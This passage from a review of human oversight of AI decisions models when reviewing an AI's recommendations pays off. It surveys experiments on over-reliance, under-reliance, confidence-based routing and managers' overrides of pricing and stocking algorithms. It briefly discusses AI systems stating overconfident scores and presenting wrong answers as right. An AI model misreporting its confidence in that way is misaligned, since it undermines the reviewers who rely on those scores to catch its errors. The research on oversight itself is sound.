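When k is $40 and the system is wrong 5% of the time, correcting 10% of errors lowers the average loss to $184, and a review gains $2.02 before its cost. Correcting 50% lowers the loss to $120 and the gain to $1.32. A review costs $1.50, so it pays when 10% of errors are corrected but not when 50% are. It breaks even at a correction rate of about 40%.

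Correction matters much less if k is close to L. If half of all errors are corrected but each corrected error still causes a loss of $180, review gains $2.09 before its cost, almost as much as it would if no errors were corrected. This happens, for example, when a benefits agency restores a payment after the claimant has lost their home.

The calculation assumes that wrong refusals and wrong payments cause equal losses and are equally likely to be corrected later. If so, later correction reduces the benefit of the clerk removing errors and the harm of the clerk adding them by the same proportion. This can make a useful review worth less than it costs, but it cannot make a harmful reviewer useful.

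The second assumption fails when only refused people appeal. Suppose appeals correct half of all wrong refusals, and nobody reports a wrong payment. If a clerk checks proposed refusals, each error caught saves $120 on average, because appeals would have corrected half of these errors anyway. Each mistaken override creates a wrong payment that costs the full $200. The gain before the cost of checking is 0.03 × $120 − 0.019 × $200, or −$0.20, so the shop loses money even before paying the clerk. If the clerk checks proposed payments instead, with the same error and catch rates, the gain is 0.03 × $200 − 0.019 × $120, or $3.72.

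By this reasoning, a shop with a busy appeals desk should have its clerks check payments, but the American insurance laws described earlier require people to check refusals. The difference can come from how heavily each side's loss counts. If a wrong refusal counts one and a half times as much as a wrong payment, checking refusals gains $1.60 before cost and just pays for itself. A shop may instead count only its own losses, in which case it will undervalue a check on refusals.

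The answer also depends on how many people appeal. If appeals correct only 10% of wrong refusals, checking refusals gains $1.72 before the cost of the check, even when both kinds of error count equally. The section on records of appeals gives measured correction rates.

### Private information and the broken leg

A reviewer needs some way to tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. The clearest way is to have information the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula based on a professor's habits predicts that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in its data.

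A similar case at the refund desk is a driver who marks parcels as delivered while they are still at the depot. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. This driver handled 25 of the parcels, and 20 of those refusals are wrong. A clerk who overrides all 25 and confirms the rest catches only 40% of the errors but overturns just five of the 950 correct refusals. The gain is $3.00 a case before the cost of the review, compared with $2.20 for the earlier clerk, who caught 60% of the errors.

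If both kinds of error are equally harmful, an override helps on average when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right, given everything the clerk knows. A vague suspicion seldom meets this test. A clue that is twice as common among wrong refusals as among right ones raises the chance of an error only from 5% to about 10%. The clerk might have good reason to ask the carrier a question, but without further evidence should still confirm the refusal.

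Meehl did not think experts should override formulas freely. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, argued that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make so many that their harmful changes outnumber their helpful ones. In the terms used here, (1 − e)f exceeds es. Unlike a real broken leg, many of the details that lead people to depart from a formula are neither strong evidence nor easy to verify.

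The advantage may also be temporary. Once the shop knows about the driver, its engineers can add that fact to the system's data, and the clerk no longer knows anything extra about those parcels. Private information gives a lasting reason for human review only where unusual facts keep appearing and reviewers can learn them. A clerk who sees the same data as the system and never speaks to customers can't learn such facts.

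### Authority as a reason to look

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers often have to work to find the relevant facts, and they may work less as the system improves. Suppose a new version of the refund system lowers its error rate from 5% to 3.5%, and the clerk, who now expects fewer mistakes, catches 30% of them instead of 60%. If the clerk still spoils 2% of right answers, 4.4% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 3.9% before the upgrade. But a less attentive clerk may also make fewer needless changes. If the clerk spoils only 1% of right answers, the final error rate is 3.4%, lower than before the upgrade.

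In the model by Athey and colleagues, giving a person authority over the decision gives them a reason to look into the facts. In the earlier example, the worker learns the facts in 60% of cases with the final say and in 20% without it, while the AI finds the organisation's best option in 80% of cases. Suppose the organisation receives 1 if its own best option goes ahead, α if the worker's favourite does, and nothing if neither the worker nor the AI finds an option. If the party with authority finds nothing, it follows the other party.

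The organisation's expected payoff is 0.6α + 0.4 × 0.8 if the worker decides and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2α if the AI decides. When α is 0.95, so that the worker wants nearly what the organisation wants, the expected payoff is 0.89 if the worker decides and 0.84 if the AI does. When α is 0.7, the figures are 0.74 and 0.83. The organisation should let the worker decide if α is above about 0.86.

In this example, the AI finds an option more often than the worker does, yet the organisation can do better with the worker in charge. The AI finds nothing in a fifth of cases, and a worker without authority has usually stopped looking by then. When the worker has authority, at least one of them finds an option in 92% of cases, compared with 84% when the AI has authority.

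A better AI can also leave the organisation worse off. With α still at 0.95 and the worker in charge, an AI that finds the answer 20% of the time gives the organisation a payoff of 0.875. If the AI finds the answer 50% of the time, the payoff falls to about 0.84, because the worker's lost effort outweighs the AI's improvement. At 80% the payoff rises to 0.89, and at about 95% the organisation does better to let the AI decide. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants effort from its workers may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability.

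In the model, an organization may also adopt a biased AI, called "antagonistic AI". Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Athey's explanation that people make more effort if they dislike what will happen when they don't pay attention. For example, a hiring manager who prefers applicants like himself might read every application more closely if the AI recommended other people. But if he also has the final say, he can use what he learns to hire the people he preferred all along. Letting the AI overrule him would prevent this, but it would also reduce his motivation to read the applications closely.

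The argument applies to a reviewer who cares which option goes ahead and has time to investigate. A clerk whose pay depends on the number of files closed gains little from having the final say. The model also leaves out the main problem at the refund desk, which is that the AI can present a wrong answer as a right one. In the model, the AI either finds the organisation's best option or finds nothing.

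### Routing by the AI's confidence

An organisation can send some cases to a person and leave the rest to the system. *READY or Not* (2026) traces the theory of this kind of routing to Chow's rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. Under the review formula, a case should go to a person if the system's probability of error on that case is above the break-even rate, which was 4.4% for the $200 refund. The system's confidence score is used to estimate that probability.

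Routing low-confidence answers to a human works well when the errors are concentrated among them. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports results for a small language model on 1,218 test prompts. The model was wrong on 7.3% of them, but on only 2.6% of the 975 prompts where it was most confident. The remaining 243 answers therefore contained about 64 errors, a rate of 26%.

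If these were refund recommendations and the three-minute clerk reviewed them, each review of an uncertain case would gain about $28.70 before cost, while each review of a confident one would lose 82 cents. The shop would do better to review only the uncertain fifth than to review everything. But the clerk would then never see 25 of the errors, more than a quarter of the total, so neither a more careful clerk nor a longer review would catch them.

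On harder tasks, most of a model's confident answers can be wrong. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested routing from small language models to larger ones, with no human reviewers. On a multilingual reasoning test, 63% to 86% of the answers in the small models' most confident fifth were wrong. Low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model could correct.

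Researchers have generally found that the confidence language models state in words is too high, according to *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026). If the scores are all too high by a similar amount, engineers can compensate by raising the threshold. Raising it doesn't solve the problem if wrong answers score as highly as right ones.

A threshold that works for one version of a system may also fail for another. Yorke (*Beyond accuracy*, 2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. Its accuracy against human coders' labels stayed between 68% and 70%. But a hypothetical rule sending every output with a score below 0.99 to human review would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one version and 41.0% under another.

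Under the default version, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. When the instructions asked the model to reason step by step before answering, nearly every output scored close to one, and the rule made almost no difference. The procedure may have taken the score before the final answer, so the scores may not reflect the model's confidence in its label. An organisation could make the same mistake, and its records would show only that few cases needed review.

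Asking the system again would not have solved the problem. For 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Some of these disagreements may come from coders' mistakes or from questions that fit two topics, but a rule that sent only inconsistent answers to a person would have missed all 191.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that routing raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is right more often than the system on the routed cases. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can therefore still help. The small language model in the example was right on 93% of all cases but only 74% of the uncertain ones, so a reviewer would have to beat 74% on those. However, cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. *READY or Not* notes that the share of cases a system passes on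 does not show what happens to them afterwards.

Reviewing some cases that the system has not flagged is a partial remedy for confident errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Its AI flags possible payment errors for staff to correct, but it cannot detect some types of error. When staff corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 reached it by adding ordinary review of unflagged cases. With perfect correction of flagged errors, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Better correction therefore helped, but even perfect correction of flagged errors could not make up for the errors that the AI missed.

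Checking a large enough random sample of the automatically accepted cases would also show how many confident errors remain. By a formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a shop that finds no errors in 100 random cases can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error. These figures hold only if the cases are independent, so a hundred parcels from the same driver would provide much less assurance.

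### Consumers who override a shopping agent

The review formula assumes that an AI's error rate stays the same when people try to exploit it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) drops this assumption in a simulated market with six sellers, a platform that ranks their products, and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The agent tends to choose products near the top of the list and responds to badges and the wording of descriptions. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which rankings and descriptions earn them more. Consumer surplus (the chosen product's quality minus its price) ends up 37.1% lower than when the platform ranks by quality and the sellers do not manipulate their descriptions.

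Affonso then has consumers override the agent with a fixed probability, ignoring its recommendation and taking the highest-quality product. The loss falls to 33.7% if consumers override 10% of recommendations, and to 15.1% if they override half.

When these consumers override the agent, they always pick the best product, so they never replace a good choice with a worse one. But they override at random, so they are no more likely to step in when the agent has chosen badly. Real consumers would make mistakes but might focus on purchases that looked suspicious, so the simulation could overstate or understate what overrides achieve.

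The remaining loss of 15.1% appears to be relative to a fair market in which equally many consumers override. In the model, the best product gives a surplus of 0.41, and the average surplus in the exploited market is 0.191. If half the consumers got the best product and the other half got the exploited-market average, the overall average would be about 0.30. That is almost the same as in the fair market without overrides, so there would be almost no loss relative to that market.

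Removing the agent's biases worked better than overriding its choices. With an unbiased agent, the platform and sellers had nothing to exploit, so the loss disappeared without any overrides. All these results come from a model without real consumers, and Affonso set the agent's biases from tests of earlier systems such as GPT-4.1, so the percentages do not predict the harm from current shopping agents.

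## Laboratory experiments: do people catch the AI's mistakes?

In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count how many of the AI's errors people correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. In most of these experiments, a person sees an AI system's recommendation and then makes the final choice. People generally decide better with the recommendation than without it. But when the AI is more accurate than they are, they tend to do worse than the AI would have done alone.

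### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks as different as identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they vary.

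On average, people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

A shop deciding whether to give its clerks an AI tool needs to compare clerks using the tool with clerks working alone. If it already has the tool and wants to know whether clerks should still approve each refund, it needs to compare clerks using the tool with the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why doing better than an unaided person is too easy a test for the second decision. Someone paired with a more accurate AI can pass it by always agreeing with the AI, in which case there is little reason to involve a person, apart from law and ethics.

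Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the 2024 meta-analysis, illustrate both outcomes. Each task used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people were 14 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

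The pattern held across the whole sample. The pair outperformed the people by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the start, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer, but did not test this. If the pattern applies at work, reviewers help most when a system is less accurate than they are, and do harm when it is more accurate, which is when an organisation has most reason to let it decide.

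The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair fell 0.27 short of the better of the two working alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair was 0.19 ahead, although this estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Deciding whether to pay a refund is a choice between fixed options, while drafting the letter to the customer is a creation task.

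Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. The comparison with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the pairs, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. The average gain over people alone may be too high, since the preprint version, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reports signs that experiments showing such gains were more likely to be published. It found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

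### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older programs that classify or predict, so its results are partly out of date. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, a hint that the problem was fading.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in a newer and larger sample of 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI help scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments behind that figure reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The interval overlaps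 with the one from 2024, so the figures don't show that pairs have become worse, and they give no sign of improvement.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions in the first round of screening and 83% of those made after reading the full papers. It checked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong numbers. The sample includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that have since been replaced.

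Fewer than a tenth of the results in the new sample include how the AI performed on its own. The other experiments can show that a tool helps people, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone.

### Accepting wrong advice

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or by rejecting a right one (under-reliance). *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested for over-reliance by making an AI system deteriorate while people were using it. Diagnosis has higher stakes than deciding a refund, but the participants worked with recordings and no patient depended on their answers.

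The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

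Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the wrong recommendations and accepted the other 42%. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. The recordings had not become harder, so the bad advice had led people to give wrong answers where they could have reached the right ones without it.

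Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Many therefore rejected individual recommendations without concluding that the system was failing. A shop that relies on its clerks to report a faulty refund system could face the same problem, even if they correct many of the faulty refunds.

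Much older research found a similar catch rate. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Automation bias is one explanation. Another possible explanation is that participants in the heart-sound experiment came to doubt themselves. Their confidence in their own judgment began to fall before their trust in the AI did. They had heard that the system was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as evidence that they were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

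People can also research a question and become more convinced of a wrong answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In the second of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer and reasoning from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in the AI's answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

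Half of these freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same AI. They got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those without the list, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time, so after up to 16 hours of research each, at $17.50 a question, the participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

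### Rejecting right advice

The opposite failure, rejecting the AI's advice when it is right, is easy to miss because it looks like diligence. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) asked 220 Americans to identify 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories. After each choice, participants saw the recommendation of an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate, and could switch to it. One image, drawn at random, decided whether they earned a $5 bonus, so they had a financial reason to be accurate and none to avoid the AI.

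All participants knew the study would end with a short video call to announce the bonus. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare them with the average participant. The review did not affect their pay, and they had no reason to expect to meet the researcher again.

Expecting the review made people use the AI less. When the AI's recommendation differed from their own answer, participants in the ordinary group switched to it 79% of the time, and those expecting a review switched about 7 percentage points less often. The final accuracy of those expecting a review was 78.2%, compared with 80.9% in the ordinary group. Almog calculates that when they kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

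Even the ordinary group would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Their unaided answers were right 47% of the time, so the AI helped them a lot, but they still rejected enough good advice to score four points lower than the AI.

More participants felt uncomfortable about the call when it included a review (42, compared with 27 in the other group), which supports the explanation that they cared how they would look. An exploratory analysis found the effect only among participants who were not white. The subgroups were small, so this finding needs a separate test.

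Some organisations track how often reviewers agree with the AI, to detect rubber-stamping. Almog's result suggests that this could lead some clerks to reject sound recommendations to show that they are thinking, if they believe frequent agreement makes them look lazy. The effect could be larger at work than in the experiment, because the clerks' manager has power over their careers and the researcher on the call did not. But if the manager wants to see the new system used, clerks could instead agree with the AI more often.

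People also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to an audience. They may overestimate their own ability, or they may give up on a system after seeing it make one bad mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Almog tried to limit this aversion by warning participants that the AI could sometimes miss images that look easy to a person.

### Why curing one failure can worsen the other

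The first of the two studies by Recchia and colleagues allows a rough count of both failures. In it, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions before and after questioning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about the answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer, recorded beforehand, was wrong on exactly one of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, compared with 75% for the model alone.

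Their final answers were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have missed about 18% of the questions that the model got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. By the formula in the theory section, their review would have reduced errors only if they had been more than three times as likely to do so.

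Even 38% overstates how well the reviewers did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways. The rest included apparent slips and lucky guesses. Questioning an AI until it contradicts itself may also work less well with newer, more consistent models.

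Making people more suspicious of an AI is the simplest way to reduce over-reliance, but it can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a warning makes reviewers ten percentage points more likely to reject any recommendation, right or wrong. In 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 85% of the time, they would correct 15 more errors but overturn 85 more right answers. A campaign to build trust in the same system would reduce total errors, but a larger share of those that remained would be AI mistakes that reviewers had accepted.

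To reduce both failures, reviewers have to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues tried to improve this by showing half of their participants the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Those participants moved less towards the AI's answer. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. The participants who saw both arguments first were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right.

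People who saw both arguments were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% without them, but the planned tests found no reliable benefit from showing the arguments. Their stated probabilities also matched the facts less well, because they became less sure of an AI that was usually right.

Private information may explain the more hopeful result of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

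### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers often propose that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so that it cannot influence their first reading of the case. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Earlier work was encouraging, including a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues that reported less over-reliance on AI with such techniques.

The heart-sound experiment randomly assigned half of its participants to judge each recording before seeing the AI's advice. Over all four blocks, their final answers were about as accurate as those of participants who saw the advice immediately. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who judged first got only 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in a block, the gap may not recur, but the experiment does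 not support the idea that judging first protects against a failing system.

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation can still abandon it. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first could revise their answers after seeing the recommendation, and in the last block these revisions made them less accurate.

If judging first does make people hold on to their own view, they will also reject some good advice. Almog cites a 2023 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted an algorithm's advice more often when they received it before forming their own beliefs. Judging first is therefore most suitable for reviewers who are at least as accurate as the system.

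Schlicker and colleagues note that judging first takes longer, but do not say by how much. Almog's image task, in which everyone judged first, gives some idea. The first answer took about 15 seconds on average, and considering a conflicting recommendation took another seven. A disputed refund would take far longer, because the clerk would have to read the whole file.

### Explanations and confidence scores

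Explanations are meant to let reviewers check the AI's reasoning, and confidence scores are meant to show where checking is most needed. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither feature significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, and they suggested that researchers give both less attention.

The 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues is more favourable to explanations. AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included explanations. But the comparison was with people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help reviewers do better than the AI alone. The synthesis also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

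Whether participants learn the correct answer after each case may explain some of the disagreement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded which experiments gave this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI pair scored 0.31 below the better of the two working alone. With both, the pair scored 0.30 above, though this figure rests on only 24 results and could be due to chance. People who never learn which answers were wrong cannot learn to recognise a bad explanation, and may be persuaded by it.

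The finding is a correlation across experiments, none of which randomly varied whether people received feedback. It is still a reason for concern at refund desks, where clerks usually see the AI's reasons but seldom learn whether the parcel arrived.

The pooled result from 2024 on confidence scores compares experiments that showed scores with different experiments that didn't, so bad displays in some settings could hide the benefit of a good one elsewhere. A score also can't help if it is as high for wrong answers as for right ones (see the theory section). Reading a score takes almost no time, so even a small benefit would justify showing it. Reading an explanation takes longer, and checking its claims takes longer still; the freelancers spent 20 minutes per question.

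### Paying people to be right

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus. This had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the AI. Participants would earn the bonus if another AI, imitating how they questioned the model, answered a separate set of questions much better than before, and nobody earned it. A participant who understood this rule had little reason to think harder about the question on the screen, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary rewards for accuracy.

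The second study offered a reward closer to an ordinary one. The first wave of 67 freelancers received a flat fee for each question, while the second wave of 39 received an extra $15 for each right answer, which nearly doubled what a right answer was worth. Among freelancers without the AI's list of research questions, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Among those with the list, it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second. This small rise may not have come from the extra pay, because the researchers also changed the instructions and did not randomly assign people to a wave.

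All of Almog's participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet half of them gave up some of their chance of winning it to avoid looking dependent on the AI. Money can make people try harder, but effort helps only if they have some way to find the right answer. In his task, people who took longer over an image were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

### Learning where the AI goes wrong

A shop could train its clerks on the system's known errors, for example by showing them past refusals that turned out to be wrong. This training aims to help them tell good recommendations from bad ones, an ability reviewers mostly lack. There is little direct evidence on whether it works. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining the AI's weaknesses improved joint performance, but the participants were controlling a changing process rather than reviewing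 files.

The broader evidence suggests that feedback may help. Across the 74 papers, human-AI pairs did somewhat better, relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, when people learned the right answer after each case. The estimated difference was 0.34, but the uncertainty range includes no difference. In three experiments with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to follow the AI where it was better than they were, but only when something in the case gave them a clue.

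Most of the work involved in such training happens outside the training session. Before clerks can learn from past errors, someone has to find out which decisions were wrong, perhaps by calling carriers and customers about a sample of closed disputes. The lessons also become outdated when engineers change the system and it starts making different mistakes.

An organisation can instead give the AI only the parts of the work that it does better than people. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI working alone could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 synthesis, experiments that divided the work had better results on both comparisons. This is again a correlation, but it favours having software fetch the carrier's record and the clerk judge the excuse over having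 both decide the whole case.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis typically lasted one session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice or feedback. Thirty cases are too few for a clerk to learn which drivers and customers cause trouble, to become bored, or to come to trust a system that is almost always right, all of which can happen over months on the job.

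The AI also makes mistakes unusually often in these experiments. It was wrong on half of the heart sounds, a quarter of the law, medicine and language questions, and 15% of the blurred images. A refund system that is wrong 3% of the time would make about one mistake in 30 cases, which is too few to measure a catch rate. Researchers therefore raise the error rate, but people who encounter a mistake every few minutes may stay more alert than people who encounter one a day. Catch rates in these experiments could therefore be higher than they would be for a good system in daily use.

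Other features of the laboratory make people look worse than they might be at work. The doctors who listened to heart sounds could not examine the patient or look up test results, and most online participants see exactly what the AI sees. A refund clerk may be able to phone the carrier and learn something the AI doesn't know. Hullman and colleagues, cited by Berger and colleagues, argue that some experiments did not give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer.

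The experiments also provide little evidence about correcting decisions after they are made. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. Researchers could compare the accuracy of those choices with that of the AI alone, but not with that of a system in which the AI decides and customers appeal.

Finally, participants have almost nothing to lose. A wrong answer in the image task cost them at most a $5 bonus, and those who missed a heart murmur didn't have to answer to a patient. A clerk whose name is on a wrong refusal may have to explain it to the customer and a supervisor weeks later. That could lead the clerk to read the file more carefully, or to agree with the system so that they can blame it afterwards.

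## Field experiments in companies: pricing, stock, lending and hiring

A company can test its employees' overrides of a machine's decisions by carrying them out for some products and blocking them for others, then comparing profits. These experiments show whether experienced staff, with their own information and a stake in the result, improve on the machine's decisions overall. They don't give a catch rate, because they seldom reveal which individual decisions were wrong. In the two best experiments on stock and pricing, overrides lowered profit on average or made no clear difference, but they helped in some kinds of cases and hurt in others. Apart from the AI job interviewers in two recent trials, the systems in this section are mostly forecasting or scoring tools that don't use current language models.

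### Merchants at a car-parts retailer

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software recommended which parts each store should stop stocking, but merchants, the employees who choose what to stock, could keep a part anyway. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants' decision in the other 85%.

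The merchants' overrides reduced overall profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for parts whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining parts. In most of the study's checks, the average gain on a growing part was more than twice the average loss on a mature or declining one. The overall result was negative because growing parts were a small share of the total.

Software that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon reach the age at which the part wears out. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the retailer could still act on the result by letting merchants decide on parts with growing sales and following the software on the rest. That rule would be easier to apply than a confidence threshold, because the retailer can see from its sales records which parts those are.

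Store managers also override recommendations about when to reorder. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none.

### Two pricing experiments at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set prices by default. Each week it chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando.

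A second group of managers approves each country's overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business, so they would not notice a bad price on a single product.

In the first experiment, the company limited its risk by testing only the overrides that looked worst in advance. It ranked them by the difference between the profit margins its software predicted for the manager's price and the algorithm's, and took the lower half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It then blocked the overrides for a random half of the product groups for 15 days, without telling the category managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and the company blocked overrides regardless of their rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers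 had wanted to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

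The 237% rise in profit is less impressive than it looks because the starting profit was small. At the managers' prices, some products in the first experiment lost money, which offset profits on others. In the second experiment, blocking the lower-ranked half of overrides had no statistically significant effect. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but the estimated effect was also much smaller. The evidence against the lower-ranked overrides therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

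Blocking the higher-ranked overrides cut profit on the affected products by 32%, so the managers' discounts must have raised it by nearly half, although the margin of error is wide.

Huelden and colleagues point to safety limits to explain why the algorithm had not already chosen the better prices, even though the ranking came from Zalando's own forecasts. Engineers cap weekly price changes and discount depth to prevent damage when a forecast is uncertain, but managers can exceed these caps. The best overrides may therefore be cases where the manager wanted a deeper discount, the forecast supported it, and only the cap prevented it. In those cases, the manager provides a second opinion before a risky step, which is useful even if the manager has no private information. But Zalando might get some of the same gain by loosening the caps.

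Many of the bad overrides probably had a simpler cause. Category managers set the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm set a different one for each. A manager who correctly saw that a coat was selling badly in one country would also make it cheaper where it was selling well. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more from country to country.

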